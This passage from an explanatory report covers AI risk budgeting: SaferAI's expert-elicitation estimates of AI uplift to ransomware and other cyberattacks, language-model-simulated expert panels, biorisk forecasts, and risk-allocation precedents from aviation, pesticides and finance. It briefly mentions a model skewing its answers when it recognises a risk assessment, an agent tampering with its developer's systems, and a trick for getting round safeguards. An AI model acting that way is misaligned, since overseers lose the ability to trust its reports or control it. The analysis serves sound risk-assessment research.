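The experts give a range for each of the four factors, so SaferAI multiplies them using Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on repeated random draws. The computer first fits curves to each expert's answers, showing how likely that expert considers each value. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an expected harm per year. Repeating these draws many thousands of times produces a distribution of expected harm.

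For quantities such as the number of groups, the average of the fitted curve is

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the number of groups is at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 40, the average is 13.5. The high values raise the average above the most likely value, so a simulation tends to give a larger total than the simple multiplication that produced $102 million.

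SaferAI's approach takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, which preserves each expert's overall view of how useful AI is to attackers. This also affects the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks that AI doubles each of the four factors, which multiplies the harm by 16, and another thinks that it changes nothing. The average of their conclusions is 8.5 times the baseline. If each factor were drawn separately from either expert, each would rise by half on average, and the average harm would be only about five times the baseline.

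The spread of the simulation's results represents the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm, not how much harm could vary from year to year. A tolerance such as "less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year" applies to a single year, so a developer cannot compare it directly with SaferAI's results. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total harm where rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

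The simulation also leaves out some links between factors. More criminals would presumably take up a type of attack that succeeds more often, but SaferAI does not include that effect. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers tend to avoid such links because experts would have to judge each one added, and the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

### The pilot study

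SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware against a large company. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

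The experts considered five tasks from Cybench. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. SaferAI invited twenty experts, seven of whom answered every question, and discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what it was asking. The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all the tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

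The upper range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, the final answers in one group were between 55% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other group said 33%. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The other group argued that real malware development is messy, with many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do it. SaferAI had deliberately put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups, so employers alone do not explain the split.

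The discussions may have widened the gap. In the more worried group, one expert moved from 40% to 55% on that task after talking to two colleagues who were at 55% and 60%. The colleagues may have had good arguments, or the expert may have been uncomfortable being the outlier, but there were too few people to tell. Discussion can also correct plain errors, as when one expert came down from 75% to 30% on the easiest task.

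Participants had only fifteen minutes for each task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates every time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzle benchmarks would not resolve the experts' disagreement, which was about what a high score means for real crime. Tests that resemble real attacks would address that question more directly.

### The ransomware study

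The larger study, published in December 2025, covered the whole ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine may not represent the profession, because people willing to spend weeks on a study of AI risk might well take the subject more seriously than those who decline.

The experts had to estimate ten factors for the scenario, because SaferAI counted the main steps of the attack separately and split the damage into ransom and recovery costs. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, every expert made 50 estimates, each with a range and written reasons. They did this in two rounds, on their own time, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, led the discussion. To limit the work, SaferAI left out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time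 without AI.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts were suitably uncertain about their estimates. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has some reason for doubt, and should give a wider range than one who is close to the group's average. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the estimates from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations went from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly while others hardly adjusted them.

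These scores do not show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong and a confident outlier correct. But they do raise a problem for equal weighting, which gives an expert who is far from the group and unjustifiably confident as much influence on the result as any other expert.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. Part of the reason may be purely mathematical, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. The estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones frontier developers need to plan for.

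Experts explained their estimates at the workshop. Some thought that AI would increase the number of attackers by letting newcomers in, while others replied that technical skill isn't the main obstacle. Ransomware makers choose their partners carefully, and one well-known gang, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also increase the number of attempts by automating the slowest technical work, but gangs might hold back to avoid attracting the police.

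Experts disagreed about the chance of getting a victim to pay more than about most other probabilities. They could not agree on whether a model that excels at coding would also be better at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that this used to be a safe assumption, but that newer training methods can produce models that are very strong in technical subjects and no better at writing.

Some experts also seemed tired or confused. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes criminals less effective, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor.

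When the team ran the simulation, the average increase in risk was above the middle half of the results because a small number of very high values raised it. A developer that used the median instead would estimate a much smaller risk and give the scenario a different share of its risk budget. The average is the right figure because the budget limits expected harm, but it depends heavily on the experts who gave the highest risk estimates.

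### AI-simulated experts

Nine people took weeks or months to produce estimates for one scenario. Doing the same for all nine cyber scenarios, biology and loss of control would probably take more specialists than SaferAI could find, so it tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. The model answered as five characters, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a specialist in defending networks. It first worked out what a benchmark task requires, then made an estimate, and then looked for signs of over- or underconfidence. A second round did not improve the answers, so SaferAI used only one round.

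Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts' estimates with the humans' for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

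Moderate differences can produce a tenfold gap because the formula multiplies them. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 54% lower than the humans', their total is about ten times lower, even if both groups give the same chance of success.

It isn't clear which side is closer to the truth. The low estimates may partly reflect how SaferAI designed the characters, since its description of the network defender includes a bias towards conservative estimates of what attackers can do. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one model played them all. They sometimes assigned a lower risk to a model that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too. Unlike the humans, they did not become more uncertain as the model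 being assessed became more capable.

Despite these problems, interest in simulating expert panels with language models is growing. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that the models have absorbed enough technical literature and threat reports to give useful probabilities, if they see the same evidence as human experts. Simulated panels would be cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates and fast enough to repeat whenever the threats change.

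Jackson and colleagues are more cautious. They worry about circularity, because the system estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A very capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers. They also doubt that policymakers would trust the results, even if the models forecast as well as people. Risk budgeting adds a conflict of interest, because a developer that used its own model as the expert would control both the product and the estimate of its risk. The developer should at least use another company's model.

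### Results across the nine scenarios

SaferAI used simulated experts to estimate the uplift in all nine cyber scenarios, so the results depend almost entirely on their estimates. One cybersecurity expert checked the figures for implausible values. The team estimated the risk from AI as it was in October 2025 and from a hypothetical model that can solve every task in the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

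The AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised messages and researching victims. The estimated risks were significantly higher still with the hypothetical model.

The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. According to Murray and colleagues, one reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder such skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. The other is that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, which removed the very high values and so lowered the average. At least part of the decrease is therefore a side effect of the method. A developer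 should not conclude that its model reduces the risk from espionage, or use the decrease to justify more risk elsewhere in the budget.

AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more criminals towards small companies but hardly changed the number that attacked large ones.

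These figures describe risk before safeguards. They are based on the assumption that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI, and they don't account for any improvement in defences. They also cover AI of a certain ability, whoever made it. To use them in a budget, a developer would have to work out how much its safeguards reduce the risk, and how much of the remaining harm its own model adds when attackers can already use other companies' models.

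Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. They also hope that publishing detailed estimates will help experts see exactly where they disagree.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

For biological threats, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the judgements of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the estimates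 were for 2028 and for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

Taking 100,000 as the minimum, the baseline is at least 300 expected deaths a year, and the AI abilities add at least 1,200. A developer could enter this figure into a budget once somebody has decided how to compare deaths with dollars. The biology specialists produced it by judging the chance of the final outcome, whereas SaferAI's experts judged small steps and a computer multiplied their estimates. Murray and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two approaches. Small steps are easier to think about and show where the danger lies, but the modeller may overlook some routes to the harm. Somebody who judges the outcome as a whole can allow for those routes without listing them.

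In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from around the world which AI risks are the most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is most responsible for dealing with them. Participants' comments in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results, cover topics ranging from cyberattacks to energy use and inequality. Categories this broad could remind a developer of a risk it has overlooked, but they do not correspond to the specific threat scenarios among which it divides its acceptable risk.

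SaferAI wants its approach to cover loss of control too, and gives a more general formula that replaces the number of attackers and their attempts with the frequency of a triggering event, such as an AI agent starting to tamper with its developer's systems. This threat does not exist without AI, so there is no baseline, all of the risk is uplift, and experts have no historical figure to anchor their answers. Any number for loss of control is therefore much less reliable than one for ransomware, even if both are stated with the same precision.

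### What the estimates can support

A ranking of the scenarios may still be sound even though the absolute risk estimates are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same countermeasure as the most helpful. Whether a ranking is still sound depends on the kind of error in the estimates.

Suppose experts estimate the risk in three scenarios at $60 million, $20 million and $10 million, but the true values are five times as high, at $300 million, $100 million and $50 million. The order and proportions of the estimates are still correct. But a developer with a tolerance of $100 million would believe it could release the model without safeguards, because the estimates add up to only $90 million. The true total is $450 million, so the safeguards would have to prevent 78% of the risk to meet the tolerance.

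If the errors differ between scenarios, the order can also change. With estimates of $60 million and $20 million, the ranking is correct unless the ratio of true to estimated risk is more than three times as high for the smaller estimate as for the larger one. The order will probably be right when the estimates are very far apart, but may be wrong when they are close.

For example, human and simulated experts give different estimates, so a developer that used human estimates for ransomware and simulated ones for phishing could make ransomware look up to ten times worse than it should. Using simulated experts for every scenario would avoid this but still leave some bias, because they underestimated quantities but estimated probabilities accurately. They will therefore tend to underestimate scenarios in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks, compared with those in which it mainly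 makes attacks more successful.

Comparisons between cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are weaker still. Different experts answer different kinds of questions about different kinds of harm, and there is no reason to expect their errors to match. But these are the comparisons a developer most needs when it divides a risk budget. It can use a ranking to decide where to look more closely, but to set shares it has to know roughly how large the risks are. Where the estimates span a factor of ten, it would be safer to plan with the high end.

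The estimates also go out of date. The curves that link benchmark scores to risk are meant to last, because the experts judge hypothetical future models, but the curves stop at the hardest task. The best Cybench score that SaferAI used was 55%, and Mythos Preview has since reached the top of the scale, which was hypothetical when the experts judged it. Cybench therefore no longer meets SaferAI's own requirement that the best models still score well below a benchmark's maximum.

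Converting a score into a position on the curve was imprecise. The best system on BountyBench at the time had found five of its 47 software flaws, including some that SaferAI ranked among the hardest. The experts had judged models that could solve everything up to a certain difficulty, so Murray and colleagues treated this system as though it could find the 14 easiest flaws and no others.

The baseline changes too. Across companies of all sizes, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025, according to a survey that Murray and colleagues cite. As more criminals use AI, recent data on attacks without it will become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted updates after events such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new type of attack, not only on a fixed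 schedule.

A developer that releases several models a year can't assemble a human panel for every scenario each time. Limited evidence from the ransomware study suggests that the developer might save effort by having simulated experts estimate the probabilities and human experts estimate the quantities. The two groups differed most on the quantities, and errors there have the largest effect on the total.

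## How other industries divide a fixed amount of risk

A developer that has estimated the risk in each scenario still has to decide how to divide its risk budget among them, and Campos and colleagues give no rule for doing so. Other industries have divided fixed totals of risk for decades. Aircraft regulators give every catastrophic failure an equal share. Under US pesticide law, the regulator fixes the total, and manufacturers strongly influence which uses take up that total. Financial firms can divide their total by comparing each business line's expected profit with the risk it adds.

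### Equal shares in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators limit the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults produced it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. The number goes back to the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers. Britain's aviation authority derived it in three steps:

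1. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. It roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of this total, or one per billion hours.

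The authority took the third step because it considered checking the total directly too much work. A manufacturer would have had to estimate the probability of every hazard and add up the results. With a fixed limit for each failure condition, engineers can check one system without waiting for the figures on all the others.

All three inputs are rough. The first is the accident rate at the time, not a judgement about how many accidents the public should accept. The second is an estimate, and the third is an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause three severe accidents per 10 million hours, which is three times the intended total.

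The equal division is arbitrary too. Some failures cost far more to prevent than others, so unequal shares might achieve the same total risk for less money. But equal shares stop manufacturers from arguing for a looser limit on a system because it is commercially important.

The limits vary with the severity of the outcome. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, can have a probability of up to about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people.

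The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable safety record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. That limit, however, is based on an assumed 100 failure conditions, a figure meant for large aircraft.

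The rules that accompany the numbers have changed, but one dates back to Concorde. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability as sufficient proof if experience indicates the failure can happen.

In 2024, the FAA added a rule about hidden failures, which nobody notices until something else breaks. In one of its worked examples, the chance that a hidden failure is present is 4 in 1,000, and the chance of a second failure is 2.5 in 10 million. The probability of both is one in a billion, which is within the limit. The design still breaks the new rule, which caps the chance of the hidden failure at one in 1,000. Without that cap, about one flight in 250 with this design would take off needing only one more fault for a catastrophe. An AI developer could face the same problem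 if one of its safeguards stopped working and nobody noticed.

By the FAA's account, the aviation limit applies to one failure condition and is not a target for the accident rate. It is one share of the total for all aircraft systems, which was a hundred times higher. Campos and colleagues, who cite the limit as an example of a regulator setting a risk tolerance, instead describe it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one per 114,155 years of flight by a single plane.

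### The pesticide "risk cup"

Until 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed each source of exposure to a pesticide separately. That year, the Food Quality Protection Act required it to add these exposures together. The EPA can now allow a pesticide on food only if it finds "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure through food, drinking water and use around the home. Farm workers' exposure on the job does not count towards this total.

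EPA's *Agency Actions under the Requirements of the Food Quality Protection Act* (1997) compares the total to a cup. The full "risk cup" is the amount of a pesticide a person could take in every day for seventy years without a significant risk of chronic illness other than cancer. Each use of the pesticide fills part of the cup. Once the cup is full, EPA cannot approve another use until the manufacturer reduces exposure or supplies better data showing that exposure is lower than EPA thought.

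At first, EPA had little data on exposure from sources other than food, so it generally set aside between 5% and 20% of the risk cup for them and left the rest for food. If a manufacturer measured the exposure from one of these sources, EPA would use the measurement instead of the default. An AI developer could likewise hold back part of its risk budget for poorly understood threat scenarios until it has better evidence.

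The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how companies and regulators negotiate over which uses of a chemical take up its allowed risk. In 2000, it was the most widely used pesticide in and around American homes. More than 800 products contained it, and farmers used it on over 40 crops. *An Agreement Between EPA and Pesticide Manufacturers* (Bueschen, 2001) describes how EPA and the manufacturers cut back these uses. Bueschen was an EPA attorney but wrote in a personal capacity.

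The law requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. In a draft assessment in 1999, EPA used a threefold margin and found that exposure was acceptable from food but not in homes. New data then showed that newborn rats were more sensitive than adults, and EPA went back to the tenfold margin. This cut the permitted exposure by 70%. Exposure from food now exceeded the limit too, mainly because of tomatoes, apples and grapes.

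While EPA's lawyers were drafting a notice to cancel the riskiest uses of chlorpyrifos, Dow AgroSciences, which had supplied most of the data, proposed its own cuts. EPA accepted the proposal as a starting point for negotiations with all the main manufacturers, and they reached a deal a week after talks began. The companies would give up almost all household uses, phase out termite control, and stop selling the chemical for tomatoes and for apple trees that had finished blooming. They kept most other crop uses, along with uses such as golf courses and ant baits in child-resistant packaging.

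The agreement could take effect only if every company that made the nearly pure chemical signed it. Exposure to chlorpyrifos counts toward the same total whoever makes it, so one company's cuts would achieve little if another took over its sales. EPA also has to consider the combined effect of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way. US pesticide law thus sets the total by hazard, not by company. Under an AI risk budget built on this principle, all developers would share one total for, say, AI-assisted ransomware.

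Twenty years later, even the reduced list of chlorpyrifos uses no longer fitted into the cup, because EPA had found that together they could put too much of the insecticide into drinking water. In 2020, it proposed keeping the use of chlorpyrifos on 11 crops, with limits on where and how much farmers could spray. EPA's *RRVSG v. Regan Brief of respondents* (2022), a court filing, explains that the agency had concentrated on the crops likely to benefit most from the insecticide. EPA had not tested every combination of crops, and others would probably have fitted too.

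That left room for bargaining over which crops to include. Gharda, a manufacturer, asked at one point to keep corn, mint and grapes, and at another to keep cotton in Texas. Later it was willing to give up cotton, strawberries, asparagus and tart cherries, all of which were on EPA's list. Banana and cranberry growers wanted their crops added.

The two sides had not agreed when a court deadline arrived in 2021, and EPA withdrew permission for chlorpyrifos on all food, including the 11 crops. EPA defended the decision in *Chlorpyrifos; Final Order Denying Objections, Requests for Hearings* (2022), arguing that total exposure from the uses then registered exceeded safe levels. In its court filing, EPA added that it had no basis under food-safety law for choosing among the crops, since the law does not allow it to consider their benefits. In such cases, it usually lets manufacturers and the public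 indicate which uses are important enough to keep.

In 2023, an appeals court overturned the ban because EPA had not considered whether some uses could continue, as Agriculture Dive reports. The manufacturers volunteered to give up everything except the 11 crops, which had accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used in farming between 2014 and 2018. In EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024), the agency proposed to keep its permission for those crops and withdraw it for the rest. (A "tolerance" in pesticide law is the maximum residue allowed on a food, not a limit on total risk.)

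Of the three precedents, this one comes closest to letting a developer's commercial priorities influence how it divides a risk budget. But the manufacturers have little freedom, because EPA sets the size of the risk cup on safety grounds alone, and benefits matter only in deciding which uses go into it. The manufacturers also have a strong reason to compromise. No use counts as safe while the total is too high, so a company that refuses to give up any uses can lose all of them.

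### Contribution to total risk in finance

A financial firm that limits its total risk can divide the limit among its business lines according to each line's expected profit and its contribution to the firm's total risk. That contribution is usually smaller than the line's risk in isolation, because different lines rarely do badly at the same time.

Suppose a firm has a lending business and a trading business. It measures the risk of each by the standard deviation of its annual result, which is roughly how far the result tends to be from the expected one. The standard deviation is $30 million for lending and $40 million for trading. If the two results are unrelated, the firm's total risk is √(30² + 40²) = $50 million. This is less than the $70 million sum because a bad year for one business will often be a normal or good year for the other.

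The firm divides the $50 million between the lines by working out how much the total would rise if each one alone grew slightly. If lending grows by 1%, its own risk rises from $30 million to $30.3 million, and the total rises by about $0.18 million. Multiplying by 100 gives lending a contribution of $18 million. The same calculation gives trading $32 million, and the two contributions add up to the total.

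This method is called Euler allocation. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online proposal for adapting it to AI, gives a general formula, which in words is

contribution of a line = size of the line × rise in total risk per unit of growth in that line

| | Lending | Trading | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in isolation | $30 million | $40 million | – |
| Contribution if results are unrelated | $18 million | $32 million | $50 million |
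| Contribution if results always move together | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| Expected profit | $9 million | $12 million | $21 million |

Both lines earn 30 cents per dollar of risk measured in isolation. If their results are unrelated, lending earns 50 cents per dollar of risk it contributes to the firm's total, while trading earns only 37.5 cents, so the firm should expand lending and shrink trading. If profits grow in proportion to risk, the best division gives each line about $35.4 million of risk in isolation. The total risk is still $50 million, but the expected profit rises to $21.2 million.

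The calculation depends on knowing how the lines' losses are related. If lending and trading turn out to lose money together, the firm's risk is $70 million, 40% more than it planned for, even though neither line has exceeded its limit. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* acknowledges that this approach had notable failures in 2008. In that year's crisis, losses on American mortgages spread to many kinds of business at once.

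AI developers don't need this method to divide an expected-harm budget among scenarios, because the total is the sum of each scenario's expected harm, whether or not the scenarios are related. Relationships between scenarios matter if the developer also limits the chance of a very large loss. A single trick for getting around a model's safeguards could help criminals with phishing, malware and fraud in the same year, and the combined damage could be far greater than one would expect from the separate estimates.

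Contributions may be more useful for capabilities than for scenarios. Better coding adds to the risk in several scenarios, and a developer should count all these increases when deciding how much coding ability to aim for. However, Euler's formula gives contributions that add up to the total only if doubling every part doubles the total risk, and there is no reason to expect a model with twice the benchmark scores to cause exactly twice the harm.

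### Where AI differs

| | Aircraft | Pesticides | Finance | AI under the SaferAI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total | Regulator | Regulator | Firm, within regulators' rules | Regulator in principle, developer for now |
| Who divides it | Regulator, equally | Regulator and manufacturers, by negotiation | Firm | Developer, with expert advice |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and crew | Consumers, especially children | Owners first, then creditors and sometimes taxpayers | Mostly people outside the company |
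| How well the risk can be measured | Well for parts, poorly for human error | Fairly well, from residues and animal tests | Well for ordinary losses, poorly for crises | Poorly, mostly by expert judgement |

AI developers have about as much freedom as financial firms to set and divide their total acceptable risk. But most of the harm would fall on other people, as with pesticides, whereas a bank that takes too much trading risk loses its own money first. Campos and colleagues observed in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of risk tolerance they recommend. Until regulators set one, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and to justify any significant departure from the risk levels other industries accept, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. This is looser than pesticide law, because a model's benefits could then raise the total as well as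 affect how developers divide it.

Dangerous uses of an AI model are also harder to separate from useful ones. When a manufacturer takes tomatoes off a pesticide's label, spraying tomatoes with it becomes illegal, and the product still works just as well on soybeans. A developer can forbid cyberattacks in its terms of use, but criminals will ignore them, and the model can still find flaws in software.

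Criminals can also respond to the division itself. An aircraft part wears out at the same rate however regulators divide the acceptable risk. But if a developer allows more cyber risk and weakens its safeguards accordingly, attackers may notice and make more attempts, which would use up the larger share faster than the experts estimated.

Each of the three industries divides only one kind of harm, whether severe accidents, exposure to a chemical, or financial loss. Their methods therefore don't show how to weigh financial losses from ransomware against deaths from biological weapons, a comparison that an AI risk budget covering both would require.

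The largest difference between aviation and AI is how well risks can be measured. Aircraft manufacturers can test parts and count failures over millions of flight hours, while SaferAI's estimates for AI-assisted ransomware differ by a factor of ten depending on whom it asks. Aviation also has some risks that nobody can quantify, and the FAA leaves these out of the budget. It considers the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics infeasible to calculate. It also exempts some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, from the probability limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. For this equipment, it instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

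An AI developer could do the same with loss of control by giving it no share of the budget and imposing fixed requirements, such as human approval before an agent can change security settings. It is hard to know which requirements are sufficient, though. Regulators have learned from many real evacuations what helps people get out of an aircraft, but nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an AI system.

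## Calculating the shares for a coding model

A developer that can quantify the benefits of each capability can calculate each scenario's share of the risk budget, instead of dividing the budget equally or negotiating the split. The calculation below is one way to make the proposal by Campos and colleagues precise, but it does not come from them. It covers only scenarios with an estimate of expected harm, so a developer that handles loss of control through fixed requirements would exclude that scenario.

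### The last unit of risk

Risk has no value in itself. A developer gains from accepting more of it because it can then release a more capable model or restrict users less. For each scenario, let r be its share of the risk budget, and let b(r) be the greatest benefit the developer can get while keeping the residual risk in that scenario at or below r. With three scenarios and a total budget of B, the developer has to

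maximise b₁(r₁) + b₂(r₂) + b₃(r₃), while keeping r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ B

with no share below zero.

Suppose the last $1 million of cyber risk adds 5 points of benefit and the last $1 million of biological risk adds 2. If the developer moves $1 million of risk from biology to cyber, it loses about 2 points and gains about 5. It should keep moving risk until the loss equals the gain. In the best division, the last unit of risk adds the same benefit in every scenario that has a share. A scenario gets no share if even its first unit would add less than that.

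In symbols, the slope of each benefit curve, written b′(r), has to equal one common number:

b₁′(r₁) = b₂′(r₂) = b₃′(r₃) = λ

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It shows how much the total benefit would rise if the budget were one unit larger.

*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) solves a problem of the same form in control engineering and calls λ the "price of risk". In its example, two unmanned aircraft fight a forest fire. One drops water and the other watches the fire, and the mission fails if either crashes. The operator limits the chance of failure to 0.1%. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, but the water tanker benefits far more. A computer sets a price, calculates how much risk each aircraft should take at that price, and then raises the price if the total is above 0.1% or lowers it if the total is below. The tanker ends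 up with 99.2% of the permitted risk.

A developer could try the same procedure with its product teams, but unlike the software that controls the aircraft, the teams would have a reason to exaggerate how much they could benefit from a larger share.

The rule also assumes that each extra unit of risk adds less benefit than the one before. This is plausible if a developer facing a tighter limit gives up the least valuable abilities first. But some abilities require a minimum amount of risk. If a coding model has to be able to write exploits before it can reliably confirm flaws in software, a cyber share slightly too small to allow exploit writing may provide little more benefit than a much smaller share. The developer then has to compare whole divisions, because it will not find the best one by shifting small amounts of risk between scenarios.

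### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a total budget of $110 million in expected annual harm across three scenarios: cyber misuse, biological misuse and mass manipulation. Because it is planning a coding model, it gives a weight of 3 to the benefits that come with cyber risk and a weight of 1 to the benefits that come with each of the other two risks. An equal division, which ignores the weights, allows about $37 million per scenario.

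To apply the rule, the developer needs to know how benefits grow with the risk it accepts. Suppose first that they grow with the logarithm of risk, so that every doubling of the risk adds the same amount of benefit. For a scenario with weight w, the benefit is w × ln r and the slope is w/r. The slopes are equal when

3/r₁ = 1/r₂ = 1/r₃

so the shares are proportional to the weights. Cyber misuse gets $66 million and the other two get $22 million each.

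Now suppose that benefits grow with the square root of risk, so that four times the risk brings twice the benefit. The slope is w/(2√r), and the slopes are equal when

3/√r₁ = 1/√r₂ = 1/√r₃

The squares of the weights are then 9, 1 and 1, and the shares are proportional to these squares. Cyber misuse gets $90 million and the other two scenarios get $10 million each.

| How benefits grow with risk r | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Mass manipulation |
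|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling (ceiling − w/r) | $51 million | $29 million | $29 million |
| Logarithm (w × ln r) | $66 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| Square root (w × r^1/2) | $90 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Steeper power (w × r^2/3) | $102 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| In proportion (w × r) | $110 million | 0 | 0 |

With the same budget and weights, biology's share can be anything from zero to $29 million, depending on a curve that the developer has to assume. With the square root, changing the cyber weight from 3 to 2 raises biology's share from $10 million to $18 million, and changing it to 4 lowers the share to $6 million.

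Engineers can often derive the curve from physics. In the firefighting example, errors in altitude follow a known statistical distribution, so the computer can calculate how much lower an aircraft can fly for a given increase in risk. Ono and Williams gave the tanker's altitude 100 times the weight of the other aircraft's, and the tanker received about 124 times as much risk. This is close to the proportional division that a logarithm gives, which would be 100 times as much, whereas a square root would have given the tanker 10,000 times as much. A developer can't derive the relation between a coding model's usefulness and the harm from cyberattacks from physics in this way.

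Choosing the wrong curve may lose less benefit than the difference between the shares suggests. If the square root is correct and the developer uses the logarithm's shares, it gets as much benefit as it could have got from a budget about 6% smaller. If the logarithm is correct and it uses the square root's shares, the loss is equivalent to 12% of the budget. A developer that cannot tell which curve is right therefore has some reason to use the logarithm's shares, which are more even. The choice matters far more to people exposed to the biological risk, because one division allows more than twice as much of that risk as the other.

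Logarithms and square roots also rise infinitely steeply from zero, so their shape guarantees every scenario a share of the risk, whether or not the developer benefits from accepting it. A developer may gain nothing by letting a coding model assist with dangerous biology, and the right share for biology is then as close to zero as safeguards can bring it.

### Spillover and caps

The calculation so far assumes that each capability adds risk in only one scenario. Training for coding may also raise biological risk, although the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it raises cyber risk. Suppose that each $10 million of cyber risk adds $1 million of biological risk, a spillover rate of 0.1. If cyber misuse has a share of $90 million, the spillover uses up $9 million of biology's $10 million, leaving $1 million for anything the developer wants the model to do in biology.

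The developer can include spillover in the optimisation. Each unit of cyber risk then takes up 1.1 units of the budget, so the last unit must bring 1.1 times as much benefit as the last unit in any other scenario. With the square-root curve, the cyber share falls to about $80 million and manipulation gets $11 million. Biology's total rises to $19 million, of which $8 million is spillover. The biological risk nearly doubles because the optimisation gives a dollar of expected harm the same weight wherever it occurs.

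If the developer finds that unacceptable, it can cap biological risk at, say, $5 million. Cyber risk then cannot exceed $50 million, because that amount already brings $5 million of biological risk with it. The smallest share now limits the model's main capability:

largest possible cyber share = cap on biology ÷ spillover rate

The result is very sensitive to the spillover rate. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.2 would cut the allowed cyber risk from $100 million to $25 million. A developer could easily be this uncertain about the rate, since Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological misuse too limited to support even a numerical threshold for safeguards.

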